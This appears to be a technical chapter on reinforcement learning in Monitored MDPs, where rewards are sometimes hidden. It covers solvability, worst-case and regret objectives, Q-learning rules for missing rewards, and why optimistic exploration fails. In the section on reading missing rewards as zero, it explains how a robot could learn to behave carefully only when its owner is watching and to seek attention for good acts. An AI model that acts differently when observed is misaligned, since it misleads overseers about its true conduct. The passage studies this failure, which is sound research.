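$$\bigcap_{M' \in [M]} \Pi^*_{M'} \neq \varnothing.$$

If no policy is optimal for every member of the group, the problem is unsolvable, and no algorithm can converge to an optimal policy in each one. An algorithm learns only from the agent's observations, which have the same probabilities in every member. It therefore behaves the same way in all of them, and any policy it converges to is suboptimal for at least one.

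Kazemipour and colleagues use "unsolvable" more broadly. They call a Mon-MDP unsolvable if even one environment reward is never observable. In their appendix, a problem is solvable only if its group has a single member.

The choice between LEFT, UP and RIGHT shows how the 2024 and 2025 definitions of solvability differ. Suppose the hidden reward for LEFT can be anything from −10 to 1, and the episode ends after one move. If UP gives a reward of 1, UP is optimal because LEFT can at best equal it. This problem is solvable under the 2024 definition but not under the 2025 definition. If UP gives 0.1, the problem is unsolvable under both, because LEFT could be better or worse than UP and the agent cannot learn which from experience.

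The 2024 definition seems better for deciding whether a problem can be learned, because it requires only the knowledge that affects behaviour. Kazemipour and colleagues argue correctly that an agent can never learn to choose an action if it can never know that the action has the highest reward. But when UP earns 1, the agent has no need to choose LEFT.

Research on reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from human behaviour or judgements, draws the same distinction. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions often fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. They then examine how much this ambiguity matters for the tasks people need the reward function for, such as finding a good policy. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability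 in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that many earlier papers could ignore the ambiguity because, in the applications they considered, every reward function that fitted the data worked as well as the true one. Similarly, not knowing the reward for LEFT does no harm when UP earns 1.

The 2024 definition depends on knowing the range of possible rewards. If the agent knew no upper limit on LEFT's reward, LEFT might be worth 50, and the problem would be unsolvable even if UP were worth 1. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that all mean rewards lie between a known minimum and maximum.

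Given such a range and a list of the rewards that the monitor never shows, a simple test is to set every hidden reward to its highest possible value and solve the resulting MDP. If one of the best policies never collects a hidden reward, it is optimal for the whole group from the agent's starting states, because lowering the hidden rewards leaves its total unchanged and cannot raise the total of any other policy. When UP earns 1, the policy of always going UP passes this test.

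The test fails in the Bottleneck grid because the best policy depends on rewards the agent never sees. For all the agent knows, the cells with hidden rewards could give a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that stayed on them would then earn far more than the single reward of 1 for reaching the treasure.

A problem can also fail the test and still be solvable. This happens in Schulze and Evans's example of a state that every route passes through, if the robot always reaches it at the same moment. Every policy, including the best one, then collects the same hidden reward, so that reward doesn't affect which policy is best.

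A designer can use the test to see where another sensor would help. A sensor that revealed what is behind LEFT would not help if UP earns 1, but could add up to 0.9 reward per episode if UP earns 0.1.

The appendix also offers a shortcut, Lemma 1, which states that $M$ is unsolvable if and only if some indistinguishable $M'$ shares no optimal policy with it. Finding such an $M'$ does prove that the problem is unsolvable, but failing to find one does not prove that it is solvable. Suppose LEFT and UP are the only moves, UP earns 0, and LEFT's reward is hidden but is also 0. Both moves are then optimal in $M$, so $M$ shares an optimal policy with every indistinguishable $M'$: LEFT if LEFT is worth more than 0 there, and UP if it is worth less. Yet no policy is optimal for all of them, so the problem is unsolvable by the original definition, which is the safer one to check.

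### Hopeless problems

In some unsolvable problems, the agent can still learn that one policy is better than another. In the grid with one hidden cell, it can learn that walking over cells worth 0 to collect the visible +1 is better than collecting only zeros, even if it never finds out what the hidden cell is worth.

At the other extreme are hopeless problems, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling define as unsolvable problems in which every policy is optimal for some indistinguishable reward function. One example is a problem whose rewards are never observable. In their appendix, Parisi and colleagues give a slightly different formal definition, in which an unsolvable Mon-MDP is hopeless if the agent can't distinguish it from any other Mon-MDP with the same joint states, joint actions, transitions and monitor rewards.

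The two definitions agree when all environment rewards are hidden and all monitor rewards are zero, but in other cases a problem can be hopeless by either definition and not the other. Suppose the monitor always shows ⊥ and gives a reward of −0.2 for asking. The agent can't rule out any environment reward function, so the problem is hopeless by the appendix's definition. But a policy that asks is never optimal, because the same policy without the asking is always better, so the problem isn't hopeless by Mohammedalamen and Bowling's definition. The agent can at least learn to stop asking, and Parisi and colleagues remark that maximising monitor rewards is all it can do in such a case.

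Removing RIGHT from the example gives the opposite case. The agent then chooses between UP, which earns 0.1, and LEFT, which earns a hidden value from −10 to 1. UP is optimal if LEFT is worth less than 0.1, LEFT is optimal if it is worth more, and choosing at random is optimal if the two are equal. Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward function, so the problem is hopeless in Mohammedalamen and Bowling's sense. It isn't hopeless in the appendix's sense, because the agent can see what UP earns. It isn't hopeless in the everyday sense either, because most people could easily choose between a sure 0.1 and a gamble that could lose 10.

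The word "hopeless" has another meaning in partial monitoring, where the regret in a hopeless game grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The three-move problem with UP at 0.1 would fit that description, because whichever move the agent settles on, some value of LEFT makes it lose a fixed amount in every round. So a hopeless game in partial monitoring corresponds more closely to an unsolvable Mon-MDP than to a hopeless one.

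### Planning for the worst case

When no policy is optimal for every reward function that fits the evidence, the agent needs another objective. Parisi and colleagues propose the policy with the best guaranteed result:

$$\pi_\downarrow \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M' \in [M]} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}(r^e_t + r^m_t) \;\Big|\; \pi, M'\Big]$$

A policy's worst-case score is what it would earn under the least favourable reward function in the group, and the minimax-optimal policy has the highest such score. Kazemipour and colleagues define it in a way that is easier to compute, as a policy that is optimal in the worst-case Mon-MDP, $M_\downarrow$, where every never-observable reward has the lowest possible value.

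The two definitions agree because the same reward function is the worst case for every policy. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the mean rewards, where the weight on each state and action is the expected number of discounted visits to it. These weights can't be negative, and for a fixed policy they don't depend on the rewards, so lowering a hidden reward can never raise any policy's total. The agent can therefore set every hidden reward to its lowest possible value and solve one ordinary MDP, instead of searching through an infinite set of reward functions.

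In the example where UP is worth 0.1, LEFT gets a value of −10, the same as the visible snake on the RIGHT, so the agent goes UP. If LEFT actually led to the treasure, going UP would lose 0.9 per episode. If the agent went LEFT and met the snake, it would lose 10.1 compared with going UP.

If a problem is solvable in the 2024 sense, the worst-case rule nearly always finds an optimal policy, so the disagreement over the word "unsolvable" rarely changes what the agent should do. The exception is when moves tie in the worst case. For example, if UP earns 0 and LEFT has a hidden reward that can't be less than 0, LEFT is optimal whatever its value, but the rule would accept either move because both earn 0 in the worst case. The agent should break ties like this by choosing the move with the hidden reward.

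The owner who comments only on mistakes is a more serious complication. The formula above uses the worst reward function that fits the evidence, so an action that never gets a comment counts as 0 at worst. The simpler recipe gives every never-shown reward the lowest value, so an agent following it will treat everything the owner silently approves of as the worst possible mistake. The recipe is correct only when not seeing a reward gives no information about its value.

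### Two rivals to the worst-case rule

Suppose instead that the hidden reward for LEFT lies between −1 and 1, and that the only other move, UP, earns −0.5. The worst-case rule gives LEFT a value of −1, so the agent goes UP, accepting a certain loss of 0.5 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

One alternative is to minimise regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines a policy's regret in a given MDP as the optimal value in that MDP minus the policy's value. If the agent doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in, a minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret across all of them is as small as possible. In the example, going UP has a regret of 1.5 if LEFT is worth 1, and going LEFT has a regret of 0.5 if LEFT is worth −1. LEFT is therefore the minimax-regret choice if the agent must commit to one action. If the agent may choose at random,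 it can do better by going LEFT three quarters of the time, which limits its expected regret to 0.375 in either case. Randomising doesn't help under the worst-case rule here, because any chance of going LEFT lowers the guaranteed result.

No policy brings the largest regret to zero. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals with a similar difficulty, in which an agent can't tell certain situations apart, by comparing the agent's policy only with others that have the same limitation. That adjustment makes no difference here, because an agent can follow "always go LEFT" or "always go up" without seeing LEFT's reward, so both remain fair comparisons.

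The other alternative is a prior over the possible values of LEFT. Planning with a prior over rewards is usually very hard, but it is much simpler when the reward never appears. If nothing else the agent sees gives information about the reward, the agent can't learn about it, so only the average of the prior matters. If all values between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the average is 0 and the agent goes LEFT. If there is an 80% chance that LEFT is worth −1 and a 20% chance that it is worth 1, the average is −0.6 and the agent goes UP.

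With one hidden reward and one visible alternative, the three rules differ only in the value they assign to the hidden reward. The worst-case rule uses the bottom of its range, the regret rule (for pure choices) uses the midpoint, and a prior uses its own average. If LEFT is hidden between −10 and 1 and UP gives 0.1, the worst-case rule values LEFT at −10 and the regret rule at −4.5, so both choose UP. The prior's value depends on what the designer believes. The regret rule thus avoids the hidden option, as the worst-case rule does, when the possible loss is large. The two disagree when the visible option is poor and the hidden one could be much better.

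Regret is harder to compute when there are many hidden rewards. The best policy to compare against changes with the reward function, so no single MDP plays the role of $M_\downarrow$. A policy's largest regret always occurs with each hidden reward at one end of its range, but 20 hidden rewards give about a million combinations to check. This is a practical reason to use the worst-case rule, apart from any preference for caution.

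### The case for caution and its price

Kazemipour's thesis argues for the rule with the example of a robot that waters plants while its owner is away. The robot knows that watering a cactus is bad, and it comes across a plant it has never seen. The thesis recommends that the robot water the plant a few times and, if no feedback comes, treat it as a cactus and stop. This limits the harm if the plant is a cactus, and is suboptimal but not catastrophic if it isn't. The thesis also notes that pessimism is common in other areas of reinforcement learning, including learning from a fixed dataset that doesn't cover every situation and learning under safety constraints.

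The argument assumes that watering a cactus is the worst thing that can happen, which the thesis states, and that leaving the plant alone is tolerable. Without the second assumption, the robot is like the agent that accepts −0.5 to avoid an unlikely −1. If the unknown plant would die without water, stopping might be as bad as drowning a cactus, and the worst-case rule would give no reason to prefer stopping.

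The rule can also stop a robot from doing anything useful. Suppose the robot must cross a hallway three cells long to reach the plants, the hallway has no sensors, and the lowest possible reward is −10. Crossing is harmless and actually earns 0, but the worst case is a total of −30, or slightly less negative with discounting. If each watered plant earns 1, the robot will stay where it is unless there are about 30 plants on the other side. The result depends heavily on the lowest reward, which the designer chooses. If some rare accident elsewhere in the house had a reward of −1,000, the robot would have to treat every unmonitored step as though it might cause that accident.

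The agent also cannot easily establish that a reward will never appear. Someone who wrote the monitor's specification can read off which rewards it never shows, but an agent without the specification can only become more confident by trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of showing the reward, there is a 77% chance that five attempts will show nothing. It takes 90 attempts to bring that chance below 1%. If the plant is a cactus, those attempts incur 900 in unseen penalties. Trying "a few times" is therefore good advice only if rewards that can appear usually do so quickly. The Monitored MBIE-EB algorithm, which aims for the minimax-optimal policy, has to limit this search.

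Parisi and colleagues present the worst-case objective as "an appropriate starting point" and acknowledge that the best way to act under uncertainty is still disputed. It seems a sensible default when the agent has a safe alternative and the hidden outcomes could be terrible, but a poor one when every option carries some risk. In many cases it would be better to shrink the set of reward functions that fit the evidence. The thesis mentions that a robot could alert a neighbour when it meets something new, and if the neighbour can supply the missing reward, the problem may become solvable. A designer could also tell the agent that certain rewards are related, so that a penalty for spilling water in the kitchen is evidence about spilling it in the bedroom. The group $[M]$ treats each hidden reward as unrelated to the rest, and an agent that can generalise from one room to another would have to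 assume the worst about fewer rewards.

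## Handling missing rewards in the learning update

Even when a problem is solvable, Q-learning can't run until we choose what to use in place of ⊥. Parisi and colleagues show how much this choice matters using the three places A, B and C from their clipping example. A lap between A and B earns −10 and then +2, and a lap between B and C earns +1 and then −1. With a high discount factor, the best policy is to go back and forth between B and C. On every move, the agent can also ask to see the reward, and asking is free.

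Suppose the learner treats ⊥ as 0. The Q table has two entries for each move, one with asking and one without, and Q-learning uses the larger. For the −10 move, the entry with asking reflects the −10 and the entry without asking reflects a reward of 0, so the entry without asking is larger. For the +2 move, the entry with asking is larger. A lap between A and B therefore appears to earn +2, while a lap between B and C appears to earn +1, so the agent settles on A and B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it expects a total of about 100 but gets about −400.

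Parisi and colleagues then tested five rules for handling ⊥ on three versions of the nine-cell grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps. The Simple grid uses the Ask monitor, with a monitor reward of −0.2 for asking. The Penalty grid adds cells that give a reward of −10. The Button grid keeps the penalty cells but uses the Button monitor, which the agent switches on or off by moving down in the bottom-right cell.

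They trained each rule 100 times with different random seeds, using $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10,000 steps. Every run of a given rule ended with the same kind of policy:

| Rule for ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it as 0 | Asks when moving to the goal | Walks over penalty cells without asking | Walks over penalty cells, presses the button, goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Asks on every move | Asks on every move | Reaches the goal if monitoring is on, moves at random if it is off |
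| Two value tables, maximised jointly | Optimal | Optimal | Bumps into the wall at the start if monitoring is on |
| Two value tables, maximised in sequence | Optimal | Optimal | Reaches the goal safely but never switches monitoring off |
| Average of the rewards seen | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

### Reading ⊥ as zero

This rule is ordinary Q-learning with a constant $c$ in place of the missing reward:

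$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big(\tilde r_t + r^m_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\Big), \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} \hat r^e_t & \text{if } \hat r^e_t \neq \bot \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the Ask monitor, a move appears to earn $r^e - 0.2$ if the agent asks and $c$ if it doesn't. Asking doesn't affect later steps, so the agent learns to act as though each move earned $\max(r^e - 0.2,\ c)$.

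Setting $c = 0$ in this formula explains the results in the first two grids. Reaching the goal appears to earn 0.8 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent asks. When it doesn't ask, an ordinary move and a move that really earns −10 both appear to earn 0. In the Simple grid, the agent loses only 0.2, at the goal. In the Penalty grid, it receives −10 for every penalty cell on its route, and nothing in its table discourages it from entering those cells again.

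In the Button grid, even the goal appears to earn 0 when monitoring is off, so the agent has no reason to go there until it turns monitoring on. It learns to press the button but doesn't avoid the penalty cells.

Parisi and colleagues tried two other constants, neither of which gave an optimal policy in any grid. With $c = -10$, an unseen reward appears as bad as the worst real one, so the agent always seeks monitoring. With $c = 1$, an unseen reward appears as good as the goal. The agent never seeks monitoring or goes to the goal, because wandering unseen appears to earn 1 on every step. In the Button grid, it avoids the penalty cells until it reaches the button and switches monitoring off, then wanders without avoiding them.

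No constant $c$ works, even in the Simple grid. The optimal policy enters the goal without asking, but the agent learns to do this only if $c$ is at least 0.8, the apparent reward for entering while asking. Every ordinary move then also appears to earn at least 0.8, so wandering forever appears to be worth at least $0.8/(1-0.99) = 80$, and the agent never ends the episode.

A rule of this kind can get into a system without anyone choosing it, for example if a program fills in missing values with zeros. A household robot trained on such data would receive −10 for spilling water when the owner is home and a filled-in 0 when the owner is out, so it would learn to be careful only when the owner is home. This would happen without any intention to deceive, because the robot is maximising the recorded rewards, which do not penalise unwatched spills. It would also learn to seek the owner's attention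 when it was about to do something good. An owner who judged the robot by what they saw would therefore think too highly of it.

Kazemipour and colleagues explain that this reading is wrong because the task does not change when a supervisor leaves, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. But silence sometimes means approval, as when an owner watches everything and comments only on mistakes. The designer then has to record 0 when the owner watched and made no comment, and ⊥ when the owner was out, so that the robot can distinguish the two cases.

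### Skipping the update

An alternative is to update the Q table only when the reward is visible. This never puts a false number into the table, but some entries keep their starting values forever. In the Simple and Penalty grids, these are all the entries for moving without asking. The agent can find a good route only through moves where it asks, so it learns to reach the goal but loses 0.2 on every step.

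In the Button grid, the agent learns a good route for the states in which monitoring is on. If it starts with monitoring off, it has learned nothing and moves at random. The agent sees where each move leads and what its monitor reward is, but the rule discards that information when the environment reward is missing. More exploration doesn't help, because visits with hidden rewards never change the table.

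The starting values therefore determine the final behaviour. In further tests, Parisi and colleagues found that the agent always asked when the starting values were −10 or 0. With starting values of 1, it never asked and always moved at random, because the entries for unasked moves never dropped below 1 and those for asked moves could not stay above it. A designer who chose this rule for safety would get a robot that works only under supervision or doesn't work at all.

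### Two value tables

An agent that always sees its monitor reward can at least keep learning from that. Parisi and colleagues' next idea is to split the values into two tables:

$$Q^e(s^e_t,a^e_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q^e(s^e_t,a^e_t) + \alpha_t\Big(\hat r^e_t + \gamma \max_{a^e} Q^e(s^e_{t+1},a^e)\Big) \quad \text{if } \hat r^e_t \neq \bot$$

$$Q^m(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q^m(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big(r^m_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q^m(s_{t+1},a)\Big)$$

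$Q^e$ holds the value of environment rewards and depends only on the environment's state and action. A penalty that the agent sees while asking therefore also lowers the value of the same move without asking, which is why this method solves the Penalty grid. $Q^m$ holds the value of monitor rewards and depends on the full joint state and action, because moving around the environment can change the monitor's state.

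The joint version of this method picks the environment and monitor actions that together give the largest sum, $Q^e + Q^m$. It goes wrong in one state of the Button grid, the top-left cell with monitoring on. There $Q^e$ is highest for moving down, along the safe route to the goal. $Q^m$ is highest for moving right, across the penalty cells, because it doesn't include the −10 rewards and that route ends the episode soonest, which stops the loss of 0.2 per step. The sum is largest for walking up or left into the wall, so the method picks one of those moves.

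A rough calculation shows why. Bumping into the wall delays the goal by one step, which lowers $Q^e$ by about 1% of a value that is less than 1. It also delays the quick exit by one step, which lowers $Q^m$ by about 0.2. Going down delays the quick exit by two steps, one to leave and one to return, which lowers $Q^m$ by about 0.4. The −10 in $Q^e$ rules out going right. The total loss from the bump is therefore nearly 0.2 smaller than the loss from going down. Since the bump leaves the agent in the same state, the agent repeats the choice until the episode stops after 50 steps.

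The error arises because the values in the two tables are based on different future behavior. $Q^e$ is based on the agent taking the safe route from the next step on, and $Q^m$ is based on it taking the quick exit. Their sum includes the benefits of both routes, although no single policy can obtain both. Going down or right commits the agent to one route, while bumping into the wall appears to leave both available.

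The long version of the paper has an even simpler example, in which the agent starts in the middle cell, B, of a row of three and can move to A, move to C or stay. If moving to A earns an environment reward of 1, moving to C earns a monitor reward of 1, and both end the episode, then either move is worth 1 in total. Staying has a value of 0.99 in each table, because the agent could still move to A or C on the next step. These values sum to 1.98, so the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

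The sequential version avoids this conflict by choosing the environment action first, using $Q^e$ alone, and then the best monitor action given that choice. The update for $Q^m$ changes to match, so that both tables assume the same movements:

$$Q^m(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q^m(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big(r^m_t + \gamma \max_{a^m} Q^m\big(s_{t+1},\, (a^{e*}, a^m)\big)\Big), \qquad a^{e*} = \arg\max_{a^e} Q^e(s^e_{t+1},a^e)$$

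Under this rule, the agent walks safely to the goal in the Button grid but leaves monitoring on if it started on. Only an environment move can press the button, and the agent chooses those moves without considering monitor rewards. According to $Q^e$, pressing the button only delays the goal. $Q^m$ would reflect the 0.2 penalty that pressing it avoids on every remaining step, but by the time the agent uses $Q^m$, the only choice left is no-op.

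Parisi and colleagues prove that the sequential version converges to an optimal policy if the problem is invariant and meets the three conditions of their main result. In an invariant problem, some best plan for the environment is also part of a best plan overall, so the agent can safely settle its movements first and then find the monitor actions that go with them. The joint version has no such guarantee, since it fails on the row of three cells even though that problem is invariant.

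Choosing the monitor action before the move wouldn't work either, because the best monitor action can depend on where the agent is about to move.

### Averaging the rewards that were seen

The rule that works in all three grids keeps a single Q table and adds a reward model, which is another table, $\hat R(s^e,a^e)$, with the average of all rewards seen so far for each environment state and action. A counter $N(s^e,a^e)$ records how many there were. When a reward appears, the agent updates both:

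$$N(s^e_t,a^e_t) \leftarrow N(s^e_t,a^e_t) + 1, \qquad \hat R(s^e_t,a^e_t) \leftarrow \frac{\big(N(s^e_t,a^e_t)-1\big)\,\hat R(s^e_t,a^e_t) + \hat r^e_t}{N(s^e_t,a^e_t)}$$

When it sees ⊥, it leaves both unchanged. In either case, it then updates the Q table with the average in place of the reward:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big(\hat R(s^e_t,a^e_t) + r^m_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\Big)$$

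Suppose the robot spills water once while the owner is home and sees a reward of −10. Later it spills water in the same place while the owner is out and sees ⊥. If the old value of an unwatched spill is 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no future value to add, the new value is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -5$. The robot now gives unwatched spills a negative value, though it has never seen a penalty for one.

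This works because the reward model leaves out the monitor, so the agent can use each observed reward to estimate the values of moving both with and without asking. The agent also learns from every step, since it always has a reward value to use in the update. Because there is one Q table for the total reward, all its values assume the same future, which avoids the joint version's problem. In the Button grid, the agent can weigh a wasted step against the monitor rewards that step would save, so it presses the button.

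The method requires a finite table and an observed reward for every entry. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the table with a neural network to relax these requirements.

### Why the averages lead to an optimal policy

Parisi and colleagues use this algorithm to prove their main result, that a single algorithm can solve every finite Mon-MDP with the three properties from the previous section. The four-step proof also assumes that the agent's exploration is GLIE and that its learning rates satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, which are standard for Q-learning.

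1. The agent sees every environment reward infinitely often. GLIE exploration, together with the ability to get from any joint state to any other, ensures that the agent tries every joint state and action infinitely often. The condition on the monitor function ensures that some of those visits reveal the reward for each environment state and action. Truthfulness ensures that the number it sees is the real reward.
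2. Each average $\hat R(s^e,a^e)$ therefore converges to the true mean reward.
3. The values that the agent is estimating approach the true ones. The value of a policy is an expected sum of rewards, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so replacing each random reward with its mean leaves the value unchanged.
4. In the limit, the update is therefore the same as ordinary Q-learning on the joint process, which converges to the optimal values. Since a GLIE policy becomes greedy in the limit, the agent's behaviour becomes optimal too.

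The paper cites the central limit theorem for the second step, but the step relies on the law of large numbers, which guarantees that the average of many independent draws converges to the mean. The central limit theorem describes the error that remains after a given number of draws. That error has a roughly bell-shaped distribution whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. The incorrect citation doesn't affect the conclusion.

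In the third step, if every average is within $\delta$ of the true mean, then no policy's value is off by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because the error is at most $\delta$ on each step and later steps are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $100\,\delta$, so an error of 0.01 in the reward model can become an error of 1 in a value. The bound shrinks to zero as the averages improve, which is enough for the proof, but the averages have to be very accurate before the agent's policy is reliable.

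A more serious problem is that the second step needs a condition that the three properties don't include. A Mon-MDP allows its monitor to hide a reward because of its size, and the average of the rewards the agent sees can then differ from the true mean, however many it sees.

For example, suppose a robot can rest, which always earns 0, or use a cleaning product, which earns +1 or −1 at random. Over many uses, the robot sees +1, −1 and ⊥ a third of the time each. The owner may be hiding half of the good results, in which case the product earns +1 two thirds of the time and is better than resting. Or the owner may be hiding half of the bad results, in which case the product is worse than resting. All three properties hold in both cases. The robot can reach every joint state because there is only one, it sees the product's rewards infinitely often, and the owner never gives a false number.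 But the robot's observations have the same probabilities in both cases, so no algorithm can converge to the right choice in both.

The result holds if the chance of seeing a reward doesn't depend on its size once the joint state and action are fixed. It also holds if each environment state and action always earns the same reward, since every observed reward for that pair is then the same. Parisi and colleagues' test problems meet the first condition because what their monitors show depends only on states and actions. Human feedback may well not meet it, since people are often more likely to react to a bad result than to a good one. A designer who expects this has to estimate how often each kind of result goes unreported and correct the averages for it.

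Parisi and colleagues' experiments also depart from the proof by using a constant learning rate of 1, which replaces the old Q value completely at every update and violates the Robbins–Monro conditions. This does no harm in grids where each move always has the same effect, because only the rewards are random and the reward model averages out that randomness.

### How much hidden rewards slow learning down

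To measure how much hidden rewards impair learning, Parisi and colleagues compared the reward-model method with an "oracle", a Q-learning agent that takes the same monitor actions and gets the same monitor rewards but always sees the environment reward. For a fair comparison, the oracle also keeps a reward model. Both agents used epsilon-greedy exploration, with $\varepsilon$ falling steadily from 1 to 0 during training. In a second set of tests, the environment rewards had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and training lasted 100,000 steps instead of 10,000.

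The long version of the paper adds the Limited-Time and Limited-Use monitors and an Experts monitor with five experts, all described in the section on specifying monitors. In this version of Limited-Use, the battery lasts seven steps, and the agent gets a monitor reward of 1 if it reaches the goal with the battery empty. The best policy is therefore to switch monitoring on, wait for the battery to run out (for example by bumping into walls) and then go to the goal. The table gives the average number of steps each agent took to settle on an optimal policy, counting only the runs in which it did.

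| Problem | Oracle, exact rewards | Reward model, exact rewards | Oracle, noisy rewards | Reward model, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 6,703 | 10,790 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 5,686 | 9,793 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 5,640 | 11,312 |
| Experts (five) | 1,568 | 2,146 | 23,087 | 56,346 |
| Limited-Time | 1,911 | 2,109 | 26,977 | 58,790 |
| Limited-Use | 2,157 | 2,252 | 20,197 | 47,342 |

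The oracle succeeded in all 100 runs of every problem. The reward-model method succeeded in all 100 runs in the three original grids and in at least 97 in the other problems. With noisy rewards, the oracle was up to twice as fast as the reward-model method in the original grids and between 2.2 and 2.4 times as fast with the harder monitors. With exact rewards, the reward-model method took about 65% more steps than the oracle in the Simple grid, about the same gap as with noise. The gap was much smaller than with noise in the other five problems, and less than 10% in Button and Limited-Use.

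Noise matters this much because the discount factor is high. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives +0.01 for walking into a certain wall. Doing so forever appears to be worth $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, as much as reaching the goal. After 25 observations of a reward with noise of 0.05, the typical error of the average is still 0.01, and halving it takes 100 observations in total. The oracle observes the reward on every step, but in the Simple and Penalty grids, an agent that chooses its monitor actions at random asks to see it only half the time, so it needs about twice as many steps to get the same number of observations.

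The two-table methods did better in some of these tests than the summary of the five rules suggests. In the Simple grid with exact rewards, the joint version took 130 steps, the sequential version 134, and the reward model 160. With five experts, the sequential version took 1,639 steps and the reward model 2,146, probably because the sequential version's environment table has only 36 entries, while the reward-model method has to fill a Q table with 900. This is some reason to consider the sequential method when a problem is known to be invariant.

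The joint version never succeeded with five experts because the agent gets +0.001 for asking the wrong one, and collecting that forever is worth 0.1. When the agent is next to the goal, the two tables sum to about 1.001 for finishing and about $0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09$ for staying, so it never finishes. The sequential version never succeeded with Limited-Use, which isn't invariant.

With the Limited-Time monitor, each two-table method succeeded in fewer than three quarters of its runs. $Q^e$ stops changing once monitoring turns off, whereas the reward-model method can keep improving its values from rewards it has already seen.

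With noisy rewards, neither two-table method ever reached an optimal policy, probably in large part because the learning rate was 1. These methods have no reward model, so at that rate $Q^e$ keeps only the latest noisy reward for each move instead of averaging. The theorem for the sequential version assumes shrinking learning rates, which these tests didn't use.

All of these figures also depend on exploration by random choice, which wastes much of the agent's time when monitoring is limited. With Limited-Time, a random agent may spend the few monitored steps on actions whose rewards it already knows. Parisi and colleagues argue that it should use those steps to try actions whose rewards it hasn't seen. The reward model can fill in for a missing reward only after the agent has seen that reward, and the proof assumes that it will. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024)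 ask how such a model can be accurate if the agent's exploration never reveals the rewards.

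## Why optimistic exploration fails when rewards are hidden

Exploring by random choice is slow, so many reinforcement learning algorithms use optimism instead. The agent starts with a high estimate of the value of every action it hasn't tried and always takes the action with the highest estimate. This leads it to try new actions, and the rewards it sees correct the estimates.

There is a short argument for why this works. Let $v(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ and $U(a)$ the agent's guess, and suppose no guess is too low, so that $U(a) \ge v(a)$ for every action. If the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest guess, and that guess turns out to be correct, then for every other action $b$

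$$v(a) = U(a) \ge U(b) \ge v(b),$$

so $a$ is the best action. If the guess turns out to be too high, the agent lowers it and takes whichever action now has the highest guess. The argument relies on the guess for the chosen action moving towards the truth, and for that the agent has to see the reward.

### A corridor with two coins

In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other. Suppose the corridor has six cells and the agent starts in the second. Moving into the first cell collects the small coin, worth 0.1, and moving into the sixth collects the large coin, worth 1. Either coin ends the episode, the empty cells earn 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The small coin is one move away, so its value from the start is 0.1. The large coin is four moves away, so its value is $0.99^3 \times 1 = 0.970$.

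If all rewards are visible, an optimistic agent solves this in two episodes. It first guesses that each coin is worth 1, so the near coin looks better (1 against 0.970). It collects the near coin, sees 0.1 and lowers its guess. The far coin now looks better, so the agent collects it, sees a reward of 1 and keeps choosing it.

Now suppose the agent sees a coin's reward only while a monitor is on. A button in the starting cell switches the monitor on or off, and pushing it takes one step. Every step with the monitor on gives a monitor reward of −1. An agent that knows this has four sensible plans.

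| Plan | Value if both coins are worth 1 | True value | Does the agent see the coin's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the near coin | 1 | 0.1 | no |
| Take the far coin | 0.970 | 0.970 | no |
| Push the button, take the near coin | 0 | −0.891 | yes |
| Push the button, take the far coin | −2.940 | −2.940 | yes |

The agent takes the near coin and sees ⊥, so its guess for that coin stays at 1. It therefore takes the near coin in every later episode, earning 0.1 each time when it could have earned 0.970.

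Observing the near coin's reward once would have been enough for the agent to learn that the coin is worth 0.1 and go to the far coin from then on. Pushing the button and then taking the near coin would have lost the agent 0.991 compared with taking that coin without observing its reward. Switching to the far coin would then have gained it 0.870 per episode, recovering the loss within two episodes. The agent would avoid the button even if the monitor reward were 0, because pushing it would delay the coin by one step and reduce its apparent value from 1 to 0.99.

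The trap depends on the agent knowing what the button does. An agent that is equally optimistic about the button may push it early in training and happen to see the near coin's reward. But monitor rewards are always visible, so the agent soon learns that pushing the button is penalized and stops, whether or not it has seen a coin's reward by then.

### Reward models, visible rewards and bonuses

The reward model from the previous section replaces ⊥ with the average of the rewards seen so far. In the corridor the agent hasn't seen any coin's reward, so the model can only return its starting value. If that value is 1 for both coins, nothing changes. Parisi and colleagues instead start their reward models at random values between −0.1 and 0.1, which causes a different failure. Suppose the model starts at 0.05 for the near coin and 0.03 for the far one, and the learning rate is 1. The agent takes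 the near coin, sees ⊥, and replaces its guess of 1 with 0.05. It then takes the far coin and replaces that guess with 0.03. From then on it takes the near coin because of the random starting values, without any evidence about the rewards. If the two values were swapped, it would settle on the far coin.

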